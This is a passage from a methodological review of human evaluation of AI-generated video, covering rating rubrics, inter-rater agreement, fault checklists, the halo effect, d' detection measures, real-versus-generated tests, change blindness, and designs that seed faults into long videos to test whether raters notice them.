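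| Ethical robustness | 0.055 | 0.107 | −0.057 | 0.100 |
| Personal preference | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.281 |

Agreement rose on every axis but was still low. If raters chose each video equally often and never called a tie, an alpha of 0.164 would mean two raters agreed on 58% of pairs, and 0.321 would mean 66%.

The crowdworkers had received the same kind of training, so their growing agreement with the laboratory raters shows only that people who learn the same definitions apply them more similarly. The definitions themselves may not cover the right faults.

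Raters also agreed more about which video they personally preferred, a question with no correct answer. The guide told them to consider the other five axes as well as their own taste, so training may have made their preferences more alike. That is a drawback if the goal is to learn what ordinary viewers like.

Clear definitions can still leave raters with a difficult trade-off. Zhang and colleagues' guide to motion quality covers both how fluid the movement is and whether there is enough of it, while Meta treats these as separate axes. If one video has large, jerky movements and the other has small, smooth ones, two well-trained raters can see the same things and vote differently.

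### Rubrics for longer stories

Raters in *A²RD* scored videos of about one minute on six axes. Five covered consistency, transitions and story, and the sixth covered how closely the video matched any reference pictures. The scale ran from 1 (very poor) through 3 (acceptable) to 5 (excellent). At least two of the seven raters scored each video.

Averaging the axes changed which competing method scored higher. VideoMemory, which stores pictures of characters and objects for later use, scored 3.93. A much simpler method, which starts each segment from the last frame of the one before, scored 3.92. The simpler method used no reference pictures, so its average covers only five axes, while VideoMemory's also includes a 4.40 for matching its references. On the five shared axes, the simpler method leads 3.92 to 3.83.

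*A²RD* gives no agreement figure, because several videos had only two raters and judgements of long videos are subjective. Neither is a good reason to leave it out. Two raters per video are enough to calculate Krippendorff's alpha. Subjectivity makes the figure more useful, because an average score of 3 could mean that most raters found the transitions acceptable or that half loved them and half hated them.

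Described levels should help raters use the scale in the same way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MSVBench*, a benchmark of multi-shot stories, had ten people with backgrounds in animation rate videos from 20 systems. The raters received training and scored four axes, with a description for every score. In short, the levels for consistency were:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | A character's identity or the layout of a scene changes completely after a cut |
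| 2 | The character is recognisable, but clothing suddenly changes colour, the face deforms badly or the style jumps |
| 3 | Identity mostly holds, but details such as patterns and accessories flicker or change in some views |
| 4 | Characters and scenes are stable in most shots, with slight differences only at extreme angles or in dramatic lighting |
| 5 | Characters and spatial relationships stay stable throughout |

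A rater who notices the blue coat can choose level 2 without deciding how serious the change is. The researchers have already decided that, but not everyone will agree with them. On this scale, a change of coat lowers the score as much as a badly deformed face, which many viewers would find far more disturbing.

Some descriptions also combine different faults. On the motion axis, a video scores 1 if a character stands still when the script calls for dancing, or if a character floats or passes through solid objects. A developer who sees the 1 can't tell whether to improve the model's instruction following or its physics.

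Finer questions can show what a broad axis leaves out. *MSVBench* has raters score four properties and also uses software to measure 20. For consistency, raters gave 2.15 to Wan2.2-T2V, which works from text alone, and 2.86 to Wan2.2-I2V, which starts from pictures. The software scored the two models almost equally on the consistency of faces, backgrounds and relative sizes, but for clothing it gave Wan2.2-T2V 2.04 out of 5 and Wan2.2-I2V 3.62. Clothing was probably the main problem, and a separate question about it would have let the raters confirm this.

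*CineForge* (2026) scores long generated stories on twenty criteria, grouped into cause and effect, directing, pacing, and character development. An automatic metric applies the criteria, and its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with expert judgements of complete episodes.

That correlation is stronger evidence for the overall score than for the twenty separate scores. A metric could rank episodes well overall even if it scored slow pacing as weak character development. Twenty questions are also much easier for software to answer than for people. A human rater who spent ten seconds on each would need 3 minutes 20 seconds after watching a one-minute video.

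### Checklists of faults

*MotionInsight* combines scores with a checklist. Each of its 6,879 videos has one designated object, such as a person, a car or a ball. Three annotators scored each object from 1 to 5 on consistency, continuity of motion and physical plausibility. If they saw a problem, they also chose one or more causes from a list of 12. All 21 annotators received training, completed a trial round and studied examples with reference answers.

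Raters' agreement on the three scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.742. That figure doesn't include agreement on the causes, and raters can give a video the same score of 2 for different reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a volleyball bounces upwards without touching anything. One rater might call that a sudden jump in the ball's path, and another impossible physics.

Zhan and colleagues kept only the causes that all three annotators had selected. This rule removes nearly all false alarms, but it can also remove many real faults. For example, if each annotator independently has a 60% chance of ticking a fault that is there and a 3% chance of ticking one that isn't, all three will tick a real fault about 22% of the time and an absent one about 0.003% of the time.

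| Annotators who must tick a fault | Real faults kept | Absent faults recorded |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 94% | 8.7% |
| At least two | 65% | 0.26% |
| All three | 22% | 0.003% |

The strict rule makes sense for *MotionInsight*, which uses the labels to train an AI evaluator, so they must be reliable. It would be a poor way to measure how often a model makes a certain mistake, because it would leave out most real cases. For that purpose, it is better to check every fault that any rater ticks.

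Longer checklists produce more false alarms. If a rater wrongly ticks each item 3% of the time, a 12-item checklist would produce at least one false alarm in 31% of faultless videos, and a 20-item checklist in 46%. Checklists also encourage raters to look for what is on the list, so it helps to include a space for anything else they notice.

### Why agreement figures from different studies can't be ranked

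*MotionInsight*'s raters reached an alpha of 0.742, more than twice the 0.339 that Zhang and colleagues' trained raters reached for video quality. The rubrics may not explain the whole difference, because the raters also did different tasks. *MotionInsight*'s raters judged one designated object and could give two videos the same score. Zhang and colleagues' raters compared whole videos and either chose the better one or called a tie.

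Rater agreement also depends on how widely the videos vary in quality. About one in six videos in *MotionInsight* was real. On the difficult prompts, the real videos averaged at least 4.7 on every axis, while the generated ones averaged between 1.3 and 4.1, depending on the model and the axis. Raters can easily agree that a horse moves better in a real video than in a generated one where its legs merge.

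To see how much this can matter, suppose each rater's score is the video's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If alpha weights disagreements by their squared size, it is approximately

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality}+\text{variance of the error}}.$$

When true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, alpha is $1/(1+0.25)=0.80$. When the videos are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, alpha falls to $0.25/(0.25+0.25)=0.50$, even though the raters are equally careful.

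The same votes can give different kappas depending on how researchers record them. Emu Video won 96% of the quality comparisons with Make-A-Video by majority vote. Suppose it received 75% of the individual votes and raters agreed 65.5% of the time. If researchers record each vote as "Emu Video" or "Make-A-Video", chance agreement is $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ and kappa is 0.08. If they record each vote as "left" or "right", and each model appears equally often on each side, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.31.

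A fair test of two rubrics would use the same videos for both, assign raters to the rubrics at random and calculate agreement between raters in the same way. It would also need to check which faults each group found.

### What extra questions cost

A more detailed rubric takes longer to fill in. If a rater takes 15 seconds per answer, six axes add a minute and a half to every video, which is longer than a one-minute video itself. Tired raters may start giving every axis the same score to get through the form.

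More axes also make it more likely that one model will appear better by chance. If two models are equally good on six independent axes, and researchers test each axis at a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 26% chance that at least one axis will show a significant difference. With twenty axes, the chance is 64%. Researchers can guard against this by naming the most important axes in advance.

A rater's general impression can also influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. Someone who loves the kitchen's lighting might give the video a 5 for picture quality and then feel that a 2 for consistency is too harsh. That rater's six scores would mostly repeat the same opinion, even though they look like six pieces of evidence.

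Raters can score axes separately when the differences are large. In the *MSVBench* ratings by Shi and colleagues, StoryAdapter averaged 3.00 for visual quality and 1.00 for motion, the lowest possible score. Its videos barely moved, so the contrast was obvious. This is weak evidence that raters would separate visual quality from consistency in a subtler case, such as a beautiful kitchen scene in which a character's coat changes colour while they are off screen.

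Researchers can estimate the halo effect if several people rate each video. First they subtract each rater's average from that person's scores, to allow for raters who are generous on every axis. Then they correlate picture quality with consistency twice, once using both scores from the same person and once using one person's score for picture quality and another's for consistency. If good-looking videos really are more consistent, both correlations will be high. If the same-person correlation is much higher, raters are probably carrying an impression from one axis to the next.

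Detailed rubrics are harder to use on long videos because raters forget details. A rater who first sees a question about clothing after watching for four minutes may have to guess what the character wore at the start. Showing the questions beforehand helps, but raters can't keep twenty of them in mind while following a story. Seeing the questions first also changes how people watch, since a rater who expects a question about clothes will look at them more carefully than an ordinary viewer would. The short hints that Artificial Analysis gives with each matchup involve the same trade-off.

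In a study of ordinary viewing, the detailed questions therefore belong in a second pass, after the rater has locked in an overall score.

### Giving each rater one axis

Another way to keep the detail is to divide the questions among raters, so that one person judges only consistency, another only motion, and so on. Each rater can then read the relevant definition carefully and watch for one kind of problem. Dalal and colleagues' one-axis comparisons of cartoons worked in a similar way.

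The drawback is that more people have to watch every video. The table assumes six axes, one score per axis and 15 seconds per answer.

| Arrangement | Rater time for a one-minute video | Rater time for a four-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| One rater scores all six axes | 2.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Three raters score two axes each | 4.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Six raters score one axis each | 7.5 minutes | 25.5 minutes |

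On a fixed budget, having each rater score one axis instead of all six would yield a third as many scores per axis for one-minute videos and about a fifth as many for four-minute videos. The single-axis scores would have to be considerably better to make up for the smaller number.

Raters who each score a single axis might be better at catching long-range faults. Someone judging only consistency can note at the start that the coat is green, whereas someone also judging motion, lighting and story may not think to. But using a single axis doesn't entirely remove the halo effect, since a rater can still give a higher consistency score because the lighting is attractive. A rater assigned to motion who sees the coat change may also lower the motion score, as the cartoon raters may have done with faults outside their axis.

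A box for other problems would let that rater report the coat. Researchers could also save time by giving each rater two axes that require similar kinds of attention. Naturalness of motion and deformed hands both require close attention from moment to moment, while consistency and story both require remembering what happened earlier.

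## How can we tell whether raters catch the faults that are there?

Researchers can calculate agreement from raters' answers alone, but to measure how many faults raters catch, they also need to know which videos contain faults. The surest way to know is to add errors to test videos on purpose, such as by changing the colour of a coat in the second scene. Researchers can then check whether raters report these errors, which are called seeded faults.

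Most of the evidence on detection comes from generated clips of 5 to 12 seconds and from real film footage, so applying it to minute-long generated video takes some extrapolation.

### High agreement after the hard cases have gone

*UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test how well AI models judge generated video. The researchers compared pairs of clips, each about five seconds long, on 15 aspects of quality. They could prefer either clip, call both good or call both bad. They discarded pairs they didn't feel confident about, which left 4,042 labels. Three other people judged a sample of 50 labelled pairs for each aspect. Agreement between their judgments and the original labels, taken together, was 0.803 (Fleiss' kappa).

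Discarding the hard pairs can produce a figure like that even if the raters are no better. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of a study's 600 clear pairs and 50% of its 400 hard ones. If there are two equally common answers, kappa is 0.48 for all 1,000 pairs and 0.80 for the clear pairs alone.

The filter suits Wang and colleagues' purpose because a benchmark for AI judges needs reliable answers. But an annotator might feel unsure about a pair that differs only in, say, a briefly deformed hand, and discard it. Artificial Analysis' quality-check matchups have the same limitation because they need a strong consensus answer.

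### A test with partly known answers

The human study in *Refrain* comes closer to measuring detection. Six professional raters with no connection to the project judged 150 clips one at a time, each in a different random order. The researchers fixed the protocol and the plan for analysing the results before they collected any ratings. The clips were:

- 60 splices, each joining two shots from different real videos
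- 30 real clips with their original cuts
- 40 generated clips
- 12 other clips, including five that joined two shots from one real video after software had edited each shot differently
- 8 repeats, to test whether raters gave the same answer twice.

Raters scored how well the lighting, colour, contrast and texture matched across the cut, and ignored changes of subject or place. A clip got a label if at least four of its six raters put it on the same side of the scale. The table shows the labels for clips from two collections of real footage that the researchers had gathered separately for testing. The second row is the total minus the splices.

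| Clips | Labelled inconsistent | Labelled consistent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 splices | 21 (58%) | 8 (22%) | 7 (19%) |
| 18 clips with their original cuts | 1 (6%) | 17 (94%) | 0 |

The raters rarely found fault with ordinary film editing. It is harder to tell how many mismatches they missed. They labelled eight splices consistent, but unrelated films can look alike, so anywhere from none to all eight of those labels could be wrong.

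The five edited splices are a better test because software had changed both shots. By subtracting the other groups from the totals, we find that raters labelled eight of the 12 extra clips consistent and four inconsistent, so at least one edited splice passed as consistent. That may not be a miss, since some of *Refrain*'s edits change movement or layout, which raters had to ignore.

The paper leaves the repeats out of its main results and doesn't report how stable the answers were. Eight repeats are also too few to judge any one rater, because a rater who repeats their answer 80% of the time would match on all eight about 17% of the time.

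### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

When researchers know which videos are faulty, they can calculate two rates. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of faulty videos in which the rater reports the fault. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of faultless videos in which the rater reports one. Researchers need both rates to judge a rater, because someone who reports a fault in every video has a hit rate of 100% without being able to tell faulty videos from faultless ones.

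The usual way to combine them treats each video as giving the rater an impression of how wrong it looks. Impressions vary by chance, but faulty videos look worse on average. The rater reports a fault whenever the impression passes some threshold. If impressions of faulty and faultless videos follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

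$$d' = z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(84\%)\approx1$. A $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") of 0 means that the rater reports faults just as often in faultless videos as in faulty ones.

Changing the instructions can shift a rater's threshold for reporting a fault without making the rater better at telling videos with faults from those without. Suppose raters judge 1,000 videos, 100 of which contain a fault.

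| Protocol | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults found | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Report a fault only if you are sure" | 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| "Report anything that looks slightly wrong" | 80% | 24.4% | 80 | 220 | 1.5 |
| "Only if you are sure", with replay | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 2.1 |

The instruction in the second row sets a lower threshold for reporting a fault than the one in the first. Raters find 20 more faults and raise 130 more false alarms, while $d'$ stays the same. If we counted only the faults found, this protocol would look as good as the third, in which raters are actually better at detecting faults. The second protocol can still be the right choice for an advertising agency that has someone to check every report.

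The test on real footage in *Refrain* had too few faultless clips to estimate $d'$ precisely. If all 36 splices really clashed, the group's $d'$ would be about 1.8. But with one false alarm in 18 faultless clips, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 27%. That uncertainty alone allows a $d'$ from about 0.8 to 3.2.

### Telling generated video from real

In another kind of test, people judge whether a video is real or AI-generated. Researchers know the correct answer for every clip without having to add faults themselves. *Seedance 2.0* briefly mentions such a test of the model's output. ByteDance used the results to tune the model's aesthetics, but the report gives neither the method nor an accuracy figure.

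Runway's *The Turing Reel* (January 2026) describes a test of the company's own model, Gen-4.5. Each of 1,043 people judged 10 real and 10 generated clips, all five seconds long, and could view each for up to 10 seconds. They correctly identified 56.1% of the generated clips, but also labeled 42.0% of the real ones as generated.

Runway concludes that over 90% of people couldn't reliably tell the difference, because only 9.5% got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. But with only 20 clips, someone with a 70% chance of being right on each would get 15 or more only 42% of the time. And if everyone in the study had the same 57.1% chance on each clip, about 8% would still have got 15 or more, so those who did weren't necessarily much better than the rest.

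Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated clips, each 8 to 12 seconds long, with unlimited replay. Participants spotted 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image and 43% of those made from text alone. Their $d'$ for text-to-video was 0.18, slightly above the chance level of zero, because they called only 36% of the real clips generated.

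False alarms also change how to interpret the results for outpainting, in which AI extends a real video beyond the edges of its frame. People spotted 61% of outpainted clips of natural environments, compared with 49% of outpainted clips across all themes. But they also labeled about 52% of the real environment clips as generated. Their $d'$ was 0.23 for environments and 0.33 overall, so they were more suspicious of natural scenery but no better at telling real from generated. There were only two outpainted environment clips, so the difference could also come from those particular clips.

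Shi and colleagues' eye-tracking study, in which people watched each clip once, allows a similar calculation. Its text and a figure caption differ on whether people more often accepted generated clips or rejected real ones, but swapping the two error rates leaves $d'$ unchanged. In a later study, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people gave their answers after each clip had played twice.

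| Test | Clip length | Viewing | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 5 s | Up to 10 s | 57.1% | 0.36 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 8–12 s | Unlimited replay | 60% | 0.53 |
| Shi and colleagues, first study | 5 s | Once | 66.4% | 0.85 |
| Shi and colleagues, later study | 5 s | Twice | 78.4% | About 1.6, if both errors were equally common |

People with unlimited replay did worse than people who watched once, but the two groups watched videos from different models. Sarfraz and colleagues also had designers pick the best of several attempts for each generated clip, whereas Runway used the first attempt.

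The two eye-tracking studies are easier to compare, because both used Google's Veo 3.1 and scenes from the same collection of physics videos. On those scenes, accuracy was 70.8% with one viewing and 78.4% with two. This is weak evidence that a second viewing helps, since the two studies used different people and different selections of scenes.

The eye movements give a better idea of what the second viewing adds. People first looked mostly where software predicted that the picture itself would draw the eye, but strayed further from those places the second time. In one clip, juice pours from a dispenser but the liquid level doesn't change. People mostly watched the stream on the first viewing and paid more attention to the level on the second. Even so, people's eye movements were more alike across two viewings of a generated clip than across two viewings of a real one, so a second viewing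 isn't a fully independent chance to notice a fault.

### Recognising AI is a different task from finding faults

A rater can recognise a generated video without finding a specific fault in it. In Shi and colleagues' first study, 15 of the 40 participants relied on intuition, such as a feeling that everything looked too perfect. The other 25 looked for particular anomalies, such as violations of physics.

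A rater can also identify a generated video from a single clue. If a hand melts in the first five seconds of a one-minute video, the rater can answer "generated" and ignore the rest. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show whether that rater would have noticed a coat changing colour at 0:50. Mistaking a generated clip for a real one doesn't prove that the rater missed a fault either, because the clip may not have one.

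A high score on a real-or-generated test is poor evidence that a protocol exposes faults. Researchers learn more from the test if they also ask raters what made the video look generated and when it appeared, then check whether the fault is really there.

### Changes that people miss across a cut

Long-range faults are likely to be especially hard to catch because of change blindness, the failure to notice that something has changed. *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* describes a film that demonstrates this, in which a detective questions murder suspects. While the camera shows one suspect at a time, a dark trench coat in the room becomes a white one, a suit of armour replaces a bear, and the dead man gets new clothes. Viewers feel they have seen the whole scene but don't notice the changes.

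A white trench coat is easy to see, so poor eyesight isn't the explanation. A change in plain view normally attracts attention, but according to *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness*, an interruption such as a flicker or an eye movement prevents this. The paper distinguishes change blindness from inattentional blindness, where people miss something because they are attending to something else, like the people in Wood and Simons' experiment who counted bounces and missed the cross.

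Viewers can also miss changes to the people they are watching. *Demystifying visual awareness* discusses an experiment in which Levin and Simons showed a film of two women talking at a table to people who were watching normally and people who were looking for errors. Between shots, one woman's scarf disappeared, the other's arms moved and their plates changed. The review suggests that viewers who don't expect changes may take in the general scene without checking details such as the scarf.

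People notice some of what happens during an interruption. In *Spatiotemporal jump detection during continuous film viewing*, silent film clips occasionally skipped forwards or backwards while the viewer's eyes were moving, which hid the moment of the jump. In two experiments, viewers detected 65% and 75% of the forward jumps, and 75% and 90% of the backward ones. Backward jumps may be easier to detect because they repeat something the viewer has just seen. These rates may not apply to a change in one part of the picture, such as a coat, because a jump can affect the whole picture.

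Change blindness suggests several predictions for long generated video:

- Raters should notice a coat that turns blue in view more often than one that changes while its wearer is off screen.
- Cuts should make long-range faults harder to catch. A single shot won't always help, because a door or a turn of the camera can hide the coat too.
- Telling raters in advance to check clothing should help more than showing them the new coat for longer.
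- A slow shift in colour should be easy to miss even without an interruption, because there is no sudden change to attract attention.

We can't use these experiments to estimate how many raters would catch a particular fault. People rating generated video know that a coat might change, so they may notice more changes than film audiences, who expect it to stay the same. But a cut is instantaneous, and raters have much more time to forget when a character leaves for 40 seconds.

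### How to seed faults in a long video

Researchers can test these predictions by varying four properties of a seeded fault one at a time, keeping the others as similar as possible.

| Property | Example settings | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Extra finger, changed coat, moved window | A large change may be easier to see whatever its kind |
| Duration | 3, 12 or 48 frames | Longer faults give raters more time to look |
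| Position | 0:10, 0:30 or 0:50 | Raters may remember late faults better |
| Distance between mismatched moments | 5, 20 or 40 seconds | The second moment should stay at the same place in the video |

For the last row, the character could leave at 0:45, 0:30 or 0:10 and always return at 0:50. If researchers fixed the departure time instead, longer absences would also put the fault closer to the end of the video.

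*Refrain* made its training data with software that can create such changes. An image model edited the first frame of a shot according to one of 61 instructions, then a video model carried the edit through the rest of the shot while keeping the original movement. Other software removed botched results. The edits included changes to style, lighting, backgrounds, objects and people's appearance.

*Refrain*'s automatic consistency score fell by an average of 86.5% when one shot changed style, 51.0% when an object changed material or colour, and 32.4% when a subject's appearance changed. This is reasonable for a measure of style, but a test with only style changes would greatly overstate how well the score catches a change in appearance, such as a different coat. The same could happen when testing a protocol for human raters.

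Editing may also leave traces, such as a slightly blurred sleeve, that give the fault away. To control for this, researchers can make four versions of a video in which a woman leaves and returns:

| First scene | Second scene | Seeded fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Original green coat | Original green coat | No |
| Original green coat | Edited blue coat | Yes |
| Edited blue coat | Original green coat | Yes |
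| Edited blue coat | Edited blue coat | No |

If raters report a problem with the last version as often as with the second and third, they are probably reacting to the editing. Each rater should see only one version, mixed in with other videos, because seeing a faulty version beside a faultless one would remind them what the coat should look like.

Raters should say what is wrong and when it happens in the video. Someone who marks the video as faulty because of a strange hand hasn't caught a coat that changes between two scenes. If the protocol lets raters skip parts of the video, researchers need a viewing log to distinguish raters who missed the change from those who never played both scenes.

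A small design keeps the viewing time manageable. Four kinds of long-range fault at three distances make 12 combinations. With 100 independent judgements of each combination, a hit rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Adding an equal number of viewings of faultless videos brings the total for each protocol to 2,400 viewings, or 40 hours if each video lasts one minute.

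### Are seeded faults like natural ones?

The main objection to this method is that seeded faults may be easier or harder to catch than the errors video models make on their own. A researcher might turn a green coat bright blue, which is easier to notice than the slightly different green a model would more often produce. Seeded faults can also be harder to catch, because a careful edit changes only the coat, while a model that fails to keep the coat consistent may also change the face and the furniture, giving raters several chances to notice.

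Researchers can check how well seeded faults represent natural ones by testing raters on both. Inspectors would first search some generated videos thoroughly for natural faults, stepping through frames and comparing stills from distant scenes. Ordinary raters would then watch those videos under the protocol being tested. If they catch natural and seeded coat changes at similar rates at the same distance, the seeded ones are a reasonable substitute.

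Raters will miss some faults, and having two raters work separately gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second rater found half of the first one's faults. If the two searches were independent, the second rater also found about half of all the faults, so the total is about 60. Together they found 50, which leaves about 10 that both missed. The true number is probably higher, because two raters tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones.

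Seeded faults don't have to be as hard to catch as natural ones to show which of two protocols is better, as long as the same protocol does better on both. That might not hold if one protocol lets raters step through the video frame by frame. They might spot a blurred edge left by recolouring a sleeve, which no natural fault would have, and the protocol would score higher because it exposed signs of editing. Including even a few dozen natural faults in the same test would give researchers a chance to notice this problem.
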